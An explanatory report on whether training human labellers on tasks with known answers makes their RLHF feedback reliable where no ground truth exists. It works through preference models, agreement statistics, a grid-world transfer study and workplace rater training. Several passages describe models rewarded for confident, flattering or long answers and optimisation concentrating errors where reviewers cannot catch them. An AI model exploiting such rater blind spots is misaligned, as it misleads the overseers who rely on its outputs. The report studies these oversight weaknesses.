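# Can human labellers be trained to give reliable feedback where no ground truth exists?

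## What the question asks and how reliability is measured

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgment. A person, called a labeller, compares or scores several outputs from a system, and the developers adjust the system to produce more of what the labeller favoured. Some labelling tasks have answers that can be checked. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A labeller can check that requirement by looking at the first letter of each sentence. Lambert also asked two chatbots for a poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes in tidy couplets, while the other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Two careful readers may well disagree about which is better, and there is no ground truth to check their choices against.

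Researchers use "ground truth" to mean an answer or a reward that doesn't depend on what the rater thinks. A rater is anyone who judges the quality of something. The question is whether people who practise on tasks with ground truth become better judges on tasks without it. Practice here means more than reading instructions. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a survey of what machine-learning papers report about their human-labelled data, defined training as practice with interactive feedback before the main work starts, such as being told which answers were right or wrong. Such feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, so training naturally happens on tasks with an answer key, but developers often want human judgment because they don't have one.

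### How pairwise choices become a reward

The usual way to train a language model on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, and use these to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Finally, they have the language model write many new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Labellers don't read most of these new answers, and the reward model that scores them in their place can repeat any mistakes it learned from their comparisons.

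The step from choices to numbers rests on a preference model, an assumed rule for how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of 0, labellers pick A half the time, and with a gap of 2, they pick A about 88% of the time. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable.

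Now suppose that A is correct and B is wrong, and that labellers who face such pairs pick the correct answer 70% of the time. The best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in favour of the correct answer. The labellers' mistakes shrink the gap, but the order is right, so the language model still moves towards correct answers. Suppose instead that the wrong answers sound more confident, and that labellers therefore pick them 70% of the time. The gap is then about 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. Collecting more labels would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its sign.

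Labellers could realistically prefer a confident wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat preference data as ground truth, as one would treat the labels in a mathematics dataset. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these make them less sceptical than they should be. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the things that sway labellers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the fitted score represents whatever aspects of the response the labeller was using, so if labellers judged partly by length, the score partly rewards length.

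Developers can also collect preferences from AI models, which may reduce the need for human labellers. According to Lambert, AI models have largely replaced people in writing example answers. The picture for preference data is less clear. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-generated labels perform comparably to human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive asset. Lambert also says people are still needed to establish ground truth and to judge work at the limit of what models can do. Raters are least likely to have an answer key for work at that limit.

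### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, considers the case where an answer exists but the rater cannot check it. *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, describes a model that produces text, code or actions, and human raters who express preferences about them, perhaps with a stated confidence and perhaps with help from weaker AI systems. The model has more knowledge of the task than the raters do, and is trained on their preferences. AISI assumes that the outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it immediately. Its example is code that human judges cannot evaluate by reading, because they cannot tell whether or how it will run. AISI is worried about systematic error, and the causes it suspects include limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

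AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means arranging the process so that fallible judgments still produce a good training signal. It suggests experiments that weight labels by the rater's confidence, pool several raters, let raters talk before they decide, or let them question the model. These mostly change how developers gather and combine judgments. Rater training would change the judgments themselves, so it mostly complements these methods, and if it worked, it would improve all of them.

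In other tasks, the correct answer becomes known only much later. In another part of the same agenda, AISI mentions advice on how to design an experiment and notes that feedback is possible only after somebody has run the experiment. A forecast about next year's election is similar. A rater who has to approve or reject such an output today has no correct answer to check it against. Researchers could score the rater once the answer is known, but developers will have used the label long before then.

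The goldfish poems belong to neither group. There may be no fact about which is better beyond what people value, and the same may hold for how blunt a chatbot should be or how it should handle a contested moral question. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, denies that human values are an observable, coherent and unchanging target. Values depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and change over time. RLHF took its optimisation methods from control theory. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that ground truth exists in control theory and success has a clear meaning, such as whether a machine used the minimum energy. Language has no such definite measure of success. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*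 (2026), pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers, rather than a neutral human preference.

Many real tasks combine these cases. A chatbot's reply to a patient may contain a claim that a specialist could check, advice whose effect will show in six months, and a tone that some patients would find kind and others patronising. The distinction still matters because it determines what it means for a rater to improve. A trained rater can be right more often about the claim and the advice, but on tone she can at most come closer to a standard that somebody has chosen. It is debatable whether disagreeing with that standard is an error at all, especially when clinicians rate mental-health replies.

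In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, where it is difficult to specify what makes an output good. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down the rule. On other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether an AI system is safe, human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on these tasks. An answer key is therefore most valuable where untrained intuition errs in a consistent direction, which is also where a rater has the most to learn.

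### Agreement is not accuracy

"Reliable" can mean consistent or accurate. Consistency is how far judgments agree, either between raters or within one rater on different days, and accuracy is how far they match ground truth. Without ground truth, studies can measure only consistency, so they report that, and readers can easily mistake it for accuracy.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when neither rater has read the items. If two raters each approve 90% of items at random, they both approve 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82% of items.

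Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater approves, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

For the two idle raters, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If the pair agreed on 90% of items while still approving 90% each, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement rate.

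Kappa in this form suits verdicts that fall into categories. For numerical scores, such as marks out of ten, researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. Suppose that differences between essays contribute a variance of 6, differences in markers' harshness add 1, and leftover noise adds 3. The intraclass correlation is 6 / (6 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. A version that ignores harshness, for cases where only the ranking matters, gives 6 / (6 + 3), or about 0.67. Readers need to know which version a study reports before comparing it with another.

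None of these statistics can detect a mistake that the raters share. If all the raters overrate long essays, the calculation counts the extra marks as a real difference between essays, and the intraclass correlation may go up.

The accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether the raters' errors are independent. If five raters each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such raters, that rises to about 98%. If the raters share every error, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many raters there are. Any two of the independent raters agree on only 58% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while raters who share every error agree on 100%, so someone who chose the panel with the higher agreement would choose the less accurate one.

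Actual panels presumably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. If the five raters shared their errors on half the questions and erred independently on the rest, pairs would agree 79% of the time and the majority would be right about 77% of the time. But real panels may be closer to the shared end, because most readers like confident prose. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training makes this worse, because optimising outputs for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

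The same ambiguity affects *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF experiment on language. The researchers measured what they called labeller accuracy by checking how often labellers preferred the same summary as they did. Agreement averaged about 73%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed together. In the terms used here, all of these figures measure consistency. If a labeller and a researcher erred independently and equally often, 73% agreement would imply that each was right roughly five times in six. If they shared errors, they could each be right much less often and still agree 73% of the time. The 95% figure is also ambiguous, because discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

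### The claim to test

The hope that training labellers on tasks with known answers will make their feedback reliable elsewhere depends on three claims. The first is that training improves their judgment on the known-answer task. The second is that this improvement transfers to the target domain, where developers want feedback but have no answer key. The third is that someone can verify the transfer without a key.

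Each claim can fail while the others hold. People might learn nothing from practice, or learn only quirks of the practice items, such as that the longer answer in this set tends to be wrong. They might also learn something general that nobody can confirm. Training usually teaches everyone the same standard, so it may raise agreement in the target domain whether or not the standard is right there. A rise in kappa after training could therefore come from better judgment or from a newly shared mistake.

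Bowkis and colleagues include careful selection and training of judges among the ways to improve human feedback, but they consider such measures likely insufficient because they see human judgment as fundamentally limited. They argue this without experimental evidence, and their argument concerns the hardest cases, supervising research done by AI systems that may exceed human ability. Training could still help a good deal with work that is merely difficult.

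Bowkis and colleagues point out that if developers train an AI agent on an easy task and hope that the skill carries over to a hard one, they cannot directly measure whether it did unless they can evaluate performance on the hard task. The same holds when the learner is a person. One way forward is a theory of transfer good enough to predict the result. The other is to test on a stand-in for the target domain, where the experimenter has an answer key and the raters do not. For example, researchers can train labellers in one grid world, a small artificial game with a known reward, and test them in another. For AI research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, and finished research whose results the test subject has not seen. The expert's verdict can stand in for answers that raters cannot check, and the results of the finished research can stand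 in for answers that arrive late. In both cases, one still has to argue that the stand-in resembles the real target closely enough. It is hard to see what the stand-in would be for a dispute about values, since the experimenter has no answer key.

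## Labellers trained in one grid world and tested in another

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran an experiment close to the one this question calls for. They taught people to choose between short routes in a small game where every practice choice had a correct answer. They then collected the same people's choices in a different game, without telling them whether they were right.

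An RLHF algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into choices, and if people use a different rule, it infers their values incorrectly. Researchers usually respond by looking for a preference model that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the model and tried to change how people choose, without changing what they value. Their study therefore measures how far people conform to a rule, not whether conforming makes them more reliable labellers.

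### Two rules for choosing a path

In the game, a delivery van moves across a grid one cell at a time. A move onto ordinary road subtracts 1 point and a move onto brick subtracts 2. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. The labeller sees two short paths, usually of three moves each, and picks one.

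Partial return is the total points the van collects along the path, regardless of where it ends up. Most RLHF research assumes that people choose by partial return.

Regret is the number of points that the path gave away compared with perfect play. If $V^*(s)$ is the best score that the van can still earn from cell $s$, then in a game without chance events

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right).$$

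A path without mistakes has a regret of 0, and every mistake raises the regret. The sum in brackets is the best final score the van can still reach after taking the path.

Both preference models turn these numbers into probabilities with the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model. In the partial-return model, a path's score is its partial return. In the regret model, the score is minus its regret, so the path with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

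Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination. On path A it makes a detour for two coins. After three moves its score is −1, and it is now seven moves from the destination. The last of those moves earns 50 and the six before it lose 1 each, so the van can still earn 44, and its best possible final score is 43. On path B the van drives straight towards the destination along ordinary road. After three moves its score is −3, but it is only three moves away and can still earn 48, so its best possible final score is 45. Perfect play from the start would also have given 45, so path B has a regret of 0 and path A a regret of 2.

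Partial return favours path A by 2 points, so the partial-return model predicts that people will pick A with a probability of 0.88. The regret model gives path B the same probability, because regret favours B by 2 points. An algorithm that assumed partial return would treat most choices by people who look ahead as evidence against the quicker route.

People do seem to look ahead. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model and found that it predicted human choices in a grid world better than partial return did. One of the paper's examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. Partial return favours the first car because it has not hit the wall yet and so has lost no points, but few people would prefer it. Regret also measures the quality of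 a decision separately from luck, so buying a lottery ticket is still a poor decision when the ticket wins, even though the partial return is high.

However, judging regret requires more of the labeller. Knox and colleagues point out that the model assumes people can recognise good play when they see it, which is less true where they have less expertise. Labellers lack that expertise when developers want feedback on work they cannot check. Someone who cannot tell how best to continue a half-finished piece of research cannot say how much a given step has set it back.

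The two models usually give the same result for a single chatbot answer, because nothing happens after the answer ends. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models that work through many steps.

### Teaching the rule

The researchers first tested whether they could influence people's choices at all. They showed about 40 people per group the partial return or the regret of each path on the screen, without telling them to use it. When the screen showed partial return, 75.3% of choices went to the path with the higher partial return, compared with 48.6% in a control group that saw no numbers. For regret, the figures were 75.8% and 55.9%. Real labellers could not have such a display, because computing the numbers requires the reward that their labels are supposed to reveal.

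The training experiment removed the display and taught people to work out the numbers themselves. It had three groups of ten people, recruited online. Everyone learned the game by driving the van around practice maps, and one group then learned to choose by partial return, which the researchers called the "score so far". The steps were as follows:

1. People saw the score so far while they drove, calculated it for three paths and received feedback on their answers.
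2. They labelled six pairs of paths without any guidance.
3. The researchers told them to pick the path with the higher score so far and took them through an example.
4. They labelled six more pairs. After each choice they learned whether it was correct, and read an explanation even if it was.
5. The researchers described how not to choose, for instance by picking a path because the van looked likely to score more later on. People then labelled a last six practice pairs, again with feedback.
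6. They labelled 50 pairs from a map that the practice pairs had not used, without feedback.

The regret group followed the same steps but had more to calculate. They learned to find the "biggest possible score increase", the most the van could still earn, and add it to the score so far to get the "biggest possible final score". Because both paths in a pair start from the same cell, the path with the higher total always has less regret, so the labellers didn't need the full regret formula.

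Both groups practised on the same pairs. The researchers included pairs on which the two rules give different answers, so that people could not succeed by following a habit that fit both rules. Each group's answer key followed from the rule it was learning, so on those pairs the choice marked "correct" in one group was marked "incorrect" in the other.

The control group learned the game and what the running score meant, but no rule for choosing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $7.50 for this study, based on pilot timings and a rate of $15 an hour, so a session should have taken about half an hour. People who learned no rule needed about half as long. The teaching was very short compared with most professional training.

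### What happened in the new world

For the transfer experiment, the researchers recruited three more groups of ten and gave them the same training with the delivery van. They then introduced a second grid world, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. An ordinary move loses 5 points and a move through an asteroid field loses 15. A gold nugget adds 3 points and space junk subtracts 1. Arriving still earns 50 points, but the disastrous ending now loses 100. After learning these values and steering the ship around practice maps, people labelled pairs of paths in the new world. The control group also learned both games.

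The table gives the share of choices that went to the path which the taught rule favours.

| Where people gave their labels | Rule | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same world as the training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Same world as the training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| New world | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| New world | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training towards partial return carried over to the new world, where the gap between the groups was 26 points, compared with 22 in the old one. Training towards regret made a modest difference in the old world and none in the new one. The researchers also measured how probable each preference model made people's actual choices, which takes into account how far apart the two paths were. This measure showed the same pattern, with a clear improvement for both rules in the old world but only for partial return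 in the new one.

Surprisingly, conformity to partial return was higher in the test world than in the training world. The two worlds have different paths and different points. Paths may tie less often on partial return when moves lose 5 or 15 points than when they lose 1 or 2, and large differences are easier to see. The percentages from the two worlds are therefore hard to compare, and the comparison with the control group in the same world is more informative.

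Training taught people a particular way of choosing, which displaced the one they would otherwise have used. In both worlds, the choices of people who had learned partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that if training had only helped people understand the game's points, their choices would have fitted both preference models better.

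Practice scores did not predict who would follow the rule later. In the same-world experiment, everyone in the partial-return group scored the same on the last six practice pairs, so the scores could not distinguish between them. In the regret group, the correlation between practice scores and later conformity was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten people. These results do not support using a short practice test to select labellers, but the sample was too small to rule out that such a test could work.

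### Why the regret training might have failed to carry over

The researchers suggest that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game may have left people too tired to apply the rule. In a survey after labelling in the new world, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. They rated their own ability to work out the number they had learned to calculate at 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 7 (very good), compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant. In the same-world experiment, the researchers found no significant difference on either question.

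These answers fit the explanation but don't establish it. A difficulty of 2.4 out of 7 is still near the easy end. People may also have been less confident because they couldn't do the calculation in a new world, not because they were tired. To find the biggest possible final score, they have to find the best route from where the path ends. Someone who has learned to spot good routes for a van on roads that deduct few points has to start again when asteroid fields deduct 15. Adding up the points along three moves, however, is equally easy in both worlds.

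Training also had little room to improve agreement with regret. Without any training, 72.9% of choices in the new world agreed with it. People who were shown each path's regret agreed with it 75.8% of the time, though they were labelling different pairs in the old world. If about 76% is the practical limit, training could have improved agreement by only about 3 points, which an experiment with ten people per group would not have detected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar point about the small initial gap. They also suggest that future training teach people to judge regret by intuition, since people seem to do this without effort when nobody asks them to calculate it.

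The three explanations have different implications for labelling. If the labellers were tired, breaks or shorter sessions would help. If they couldn't do the calculation, they would need training in the target domain, and in a domain without ground truth nobody may be able to provide it. If they were already near the limit, the training was unnecessary. Having a group label the new world the next day would help to separate fatigue from the other two explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

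### What the algorithm learned from the labels

Developers care about the reward function they can learn from the labels, so the researchers tested this too. They split each group's labels into equal-sized sets and fitted a reward function to each set using the rule the group had learned. They then computed the best way to play under each fitted reward function and scored that play with the game's actual points. Play counted as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves.

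In the old world, labels from the regret group led to near-optimal play more often than labels from the control group. Labels from the partial-return group did comparatively badly, although that group had moved furthest towards its rule. This is mostly because of the mathematics of partial return. Suppose we add 2 points to the value of every move. Both paths in a pair of three-move paths gain 6 points, so the labels stay the same. But an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the van does best by driving around forever. The labels can differ only for pairs in which one path ends early, and the researchers had just 72 of these among their 500 pairs. When they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reaches the destination early, labelled by a computer according to the rule, near-optimal play became more common for every group.

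In the new world, labels from both trained groups led to near-optimal play more often than labels from the control group. The regret group's result is hard to explain, because its choices agreed with the regret rule no more than the control group's did. Training may have changed the choices in some way that the other measures missed. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared curves and ran no statistical test. Their conclusion that every form of training led to better learned rewards is too strong, because their own summary of results marks partial return in the old world as a failure.

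The partial-return result in the old world is a warning to developers that people can follow an assumed rule more closely without giving the algorithm what it needs.

### The labellers knew the new world's points

The researchers taught all the labellers the new world's reward before asking for labels, and hid it only from the learning algorithm. The labellers therefore had access to ground truth in the target domain, and for partial return they only had to add up the rewards for three moves. It would be useful to know that labellers apply a new reward in the way they were trained to, but this setup does not test whether they can judge without one.

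Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They wanted to imitate a project in which the target domain is unavailable while people are being trained, and teaching the points allowed them to compare people's choices with both rules. But the experiment doesn't imitate any of the three kinds of task without ground truth described in the previous section, because nobody had to judge something too difficult to check, wait for a result, or decide what was worth valuing.

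A modified experiment could come closer to the case where no ground truth exists. Researchers could show people complete journeys in the new world, including the successes and disasters that follow, but hide the points, and then compare people's labels with those points. If people who had trained with the van picked the better path more often than people who had not, that would be evidence that practice with known answers improves judgment when the answers are unavailable. The published experiment cannot provide this evidence, however large its effect.

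### Part of the effect may come from the question

The trained groups and the control group also answered different questions. For the 50 final pairs, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group was asked which path had the highest score so far, and the regret group was asked which path could lead to the highest final score. The transfer experiment followed the same procedure, so the difference between its groups probably also includes the effect of the question.

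Another experiment in the same paper indicates how large this effect might be. The researchers gave nine people per group the same preparation as the control group and changed only the question. When they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", agreement with partial return rose from 54.8% to 65.2%. When they asked which path reflected better decision-making, agreement with regret barely changed, at 68.7% against 69.9%. Changing the question without any training therefore raised agreement with partial return by 10 points, nearly half of the 22-point gain from training and wording together in the same world. The trained group's question was much more explicit than "better immediate outcomes", so its wording could account for more than half of that gain.

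The experiment lacked a group that answered the explicit question without learning a rule. Such a group would have been easy to include, because the control group already knew what the score so far was. If it had also picked the path with the higher score so far about 86% of the time in the new world, the practice pairs would have contributed nothing, and a developer could write a better question instead of training labellers.

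Wording isn't a dependable substitute, though. The researchers repeated the experiment in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that carry the van to a random exit. Chance can make a good decision turn out badly in this version, so a path's regret can differ from the change it makes to the van's prospects. One group read "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers had chosen this question to draw attention to how things turned out, but it moved people's choices significantly towards regret, which rewards good decisions whatever the outcome. Neither question produced a significant shift towards the rule it was meant to encourage. The researchers had picked the questions for the first wording experiment by proposing candidates and voting on them, and their intuitions about how people would read a question were evidently not very reliable.

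### Ten people in each group

Each group had ten people who gave about 50 labels each, nearly 500 in total. The statistical tests treat these labels as independent, but one person's labels resemble each other, because somebody who has misunderstood the rule will misapply it repeatedly.

If a share $\rho$ of the variation in conformity comes from lasting differences between people, then 50 labels from one person carry roughly as much information as $50 / (1 + 49\rho)$ independent ones. The paper gives no figure for $\rho$. If it were 0.1, each person's 50 labels would count as between 8 and 9 independent ones, and a group of ten would supply about 85. The 26-point gap for partial return in the new world would then be about four times its standard error, and unlikely to be chance. The 7-point gap for regret in the old world would be about as large as its standard error, and could easily be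 chance. Wording alone had a 10-point effect with nine people per group, which would be only about 1.3 times its standard error. The evidence that wording alone matters is therefore weaker than the evidence that training and wording together matter.

The reported p-values disagree, so they don't settle the matter. For partial return in the new world, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.049 for the difference in the share of matching choices, but the summary table marks the same result as below 0.01. The appendix names Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, while the table's caption names a different test. The value of 0.049 is also hard to reconcile with the percentages. With nearly 500 labels in each group, Fisher's test on 86.3% and 60.0% would give a value far below 0.001. This looks like a reporting error, but correcting it would not make the result much more certain, because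 none of these calculations accounts for there being only ten people in each group.

The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on a survey about the game's rules, or who ever preferred a path that ended at a sheep over one that didn't. In the same-world experiment this removed 19 of 49 people, unevenly across groups: 9 of 19 in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial-return group and 1 of 11 in the regret group. The researchers replaced them until each group had ten people. In the experiment on wording they removed 33 of 60, and stopped at nine people per group because in one group they couldn't find a tenth who passed.

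Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the people who remain are still comparable. The control group consists of the half who understood the game best, while the regret group contains almost everyone who started. This probably biases the comparison against regret training, since careful people tend to agree with regret anyway. It may also hide a benefit, because calculating possible final scores could have taught people the game so well that nearly all of them passed. In that case, the training helped most with people who would have been excluded from the other groups. A developer who hires labellers would want to know about that effect, but comparing only the people who remained can't measure it.

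### Following a rule and being right

Many of the people who followed the partial-return rule were not convinced by it. After labelling in the old world, they rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while the regret group gave their rule 6.3. In the new world the ratings were 4.8 and 6.6. People therefore agreed less with the rule that carried over. Their training included telling them to ignore the van's prospects, which most people otherwise take into account. Someone who followed the rule when comparing the two cars near the wall would choose the one that is about to crash.

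There is still a good argument for training people this way. Labels can be interpreted correctly only if the rule behind them is known, just as a temperature reading makes sense only if you know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If all labellers follow a known rule, an algorithm can infer what they value from their choices, even if they would have picked a different rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that a developer may want a particular rule because it makes learning simpler or needs fewer labels. They also suggest collecting labels under several rules, since each captures something the others miss. For example, one set of labels could record that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying the ticket was unwise.

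This argument could extend to tasks where people have to supply the values themselves. A game with known points might teach them a way to express preferences that they could then use for things that have no points. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers supplied the values in both worlds. Even if it worked, it would only make labels easier to interpret, so a labeller who is wrong about whether some code will run would still be wrong but would report her belief more clearly.

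The correct label can also be uncertain when everyone knows the points. The best possible final score is calculated as if the van will drive perfectly after the path ends. Suppose two paths have the same best possible final score, but one leaves the van beside a sheep. The regret rule rates them equally, but a person who expects the van to drive badly has good reason to prefer the path that doesn't end beside the sheep.

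*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) presents evidence from a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities influence their preferences. It proposes a preference model that resembles the regret model but accounts for how the labeller thinks the agent will behave.

The paper also shows that choices based on regret can lead to disastrous behaviour, because the trained agent will not play perfectly. It defines a labeller's ideal belief as the one whose labels produce the best agent after training. This ideal belief depends on the number of labels, the length of training and the algorithm. Even a trainer who knows every point value in a practice game would have to decide how capable an agent the labellers should imagine before marking their choices right or wrong.

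## Workplace raters trained on pre-scored examples

The labellers in the grid worlds could work out the right answer because the researchers had fixed the value of every move. Nobody can fix the value of each thing a manager says in a difficult conversation, but organisations have long trained people to rate such work. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, traces research on this training back to a 1948 report that training American army officers improved their ratings of soldiers.

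Researchers in this field replace ground truth with a consensus score, which several experts agree on after watching the same performance. Trainees practise on recordings that the experts have already scored, so the answer key is expert opinion.

### Teaching a common standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed the leading method, frame-of-reference training, in 1981. It is meant to replace each rater's own idea of good work with a shared one. They expected it to help idiosyncratic raters most, according to *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990).

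Gorman's experiment followed the usual procedure. He randomly assigned 144 undergraduates, most of whom had never rated anyone's job performance, to 45 minutes of either frame-of-reference training or control training. They would then watch executives studying at a business school play a manager in a meeting with a subordinate.

The trainer defined five dimensions (analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and sensitivity) and read out a scale from 1.0, extremely weak, to 5.0, exceptional. Trainees practised matching examples of behaviour to dimensions. The trainer then described behaviour that would earn different scores on the same dimension, such as a 2.0 and a 4.0. The trainees watched and scored a practice tape of a manager who did some things well and others badly. The trainer wrote everyone's scores on a board, discussed them with the group, and explained which scores the experts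 thought the manager should have received.

The control group heard the same definitions and saw the same rating form, but spent the rest of the session on a general film about performance appraisal. Everyone then rated four new tapes, which showed a stronger and a weaker man and a stronger and a weaker woman. The experts, three graduate students trained as assessors, had scored each tape separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

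Gorman also tested whether the training changed how people thought about performance. He asked people to rate how similar 15 kinds of behaviour were to one another, covering all 105 possible pairs. The trained group's answers were closer to the experts' than the control group's were, and people whose answers were closer to the experts' also rated the tapes more accurately.

### Four ways to miss the experts' scores

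Researchers measure a rater's accuracy by comparing her scores with the experts' consensus scores. Two raters can be equally far from the experts for different reasons, so a single number can be misleading. Suppose the experts and two raters score three employees on analysis and sensitivity. Each cell gives the analysis score first, then the sensitivity score.

| Employee | Experts | Rater A | Rater B |
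|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Omar | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Petra | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

Both raters miss every score by 1 point, so both have a mean squared error of 1. But rater A scores everyone too high and still ranks the employees as the experts do, while rater B ranks them in reverse order despite having the right overall average.

Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, worked out how to separate such errors. He was studying how well people predict each other's answers to questionnaires, but the same algebra works for job ratings. Let $e_{od}$ be the rater's score minus the experts' score for employee $o$ on dimension $d$, and let a bar stand for an average. Then

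$$e_{od} = \bar e + (\bar e_o - \bar e) + (\bar e_d - \bar e) + (e_{od} - \bar e_o - \bar e_d + \bar e).$$

Squaring each of the four terms and averaging it over all the scores gives four components, which add up to the mean squared error.

| Component | What the rater gets wrong | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall average | 1.00 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | How employees compare overall | 0 | 0.67 |
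| Stereotype accuracy | How the dimensions compare on average | 0 | 0.11 |
| Differential accuracy | Each employee's particular strengths and weaknesses | 0 | 0.22 |

Despite the names, a higher value means a larger error. Rater B's average errors for Mina, Omar and Petra are −1, 0 and 1, and the mean of their squares is 0.67. On average, he scores analysis a third of a point too high and sensitivity a third of a point too low, and the mean of those squares is 0.11. The remaining 0.22 is differential accuracy, which comes from mistakes such as missing that Omar is equally good at both.

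Rater A's leniency does no harm to a developer who collects comparisons, because it raises both scores equally. Rater B would pick Petra over Mina, and a reward model trained on his choices would learn the wrong order.

Cronbach's algebra also shows that raters can reduce their error by distinguishing less between the people they rate. Suppose a teacher estimates her pupils' IQs and gets the class average right. The real IQs have a standard deviation of 16, and her estimates correlate with them at 0.4. If she spreads her estimates as widely as the real IQs, her mean squared error is about 307. If she gives every pupil the class average, it falls to 256, although she no longer distinguishes between pupils at all. Her error is lowest, at about 215, when her estimates have a standard deviation of 6.4 (0.4 × 16).

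Researchers therefore also use a measure that dates back to *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977). For each dimension, they correlate the rater's scores with the experts' scores across employees, then average the correlations after a standard transformation. Leniency and a narrow spread of scores don't affect a correlation. On the analysis dimension, the correlation is 1 for rater A and 0 for rater B.

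### Training compared with warnings about errors

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the research on four kinds of rater training. Gorman reports that, in this review, frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations compared with control groups or no training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters.

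*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated an earlier analysis with over four times as many studies and again found that the training improves accuracy. Borman's correlation measure was among the measures that improved most. This is encouraging because raters can raise that measure only by getting better at seeing who did well on what, not just by becoming stricter or bunching their scores together.

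Rater error training, the older alternative, warns raters about habits such as leniency, halo (letting a general impression colour every dimension) and central tendency (staying near the middle of the scale). According to Gorman, it reduced leniency and halo but made ratings less accurate.

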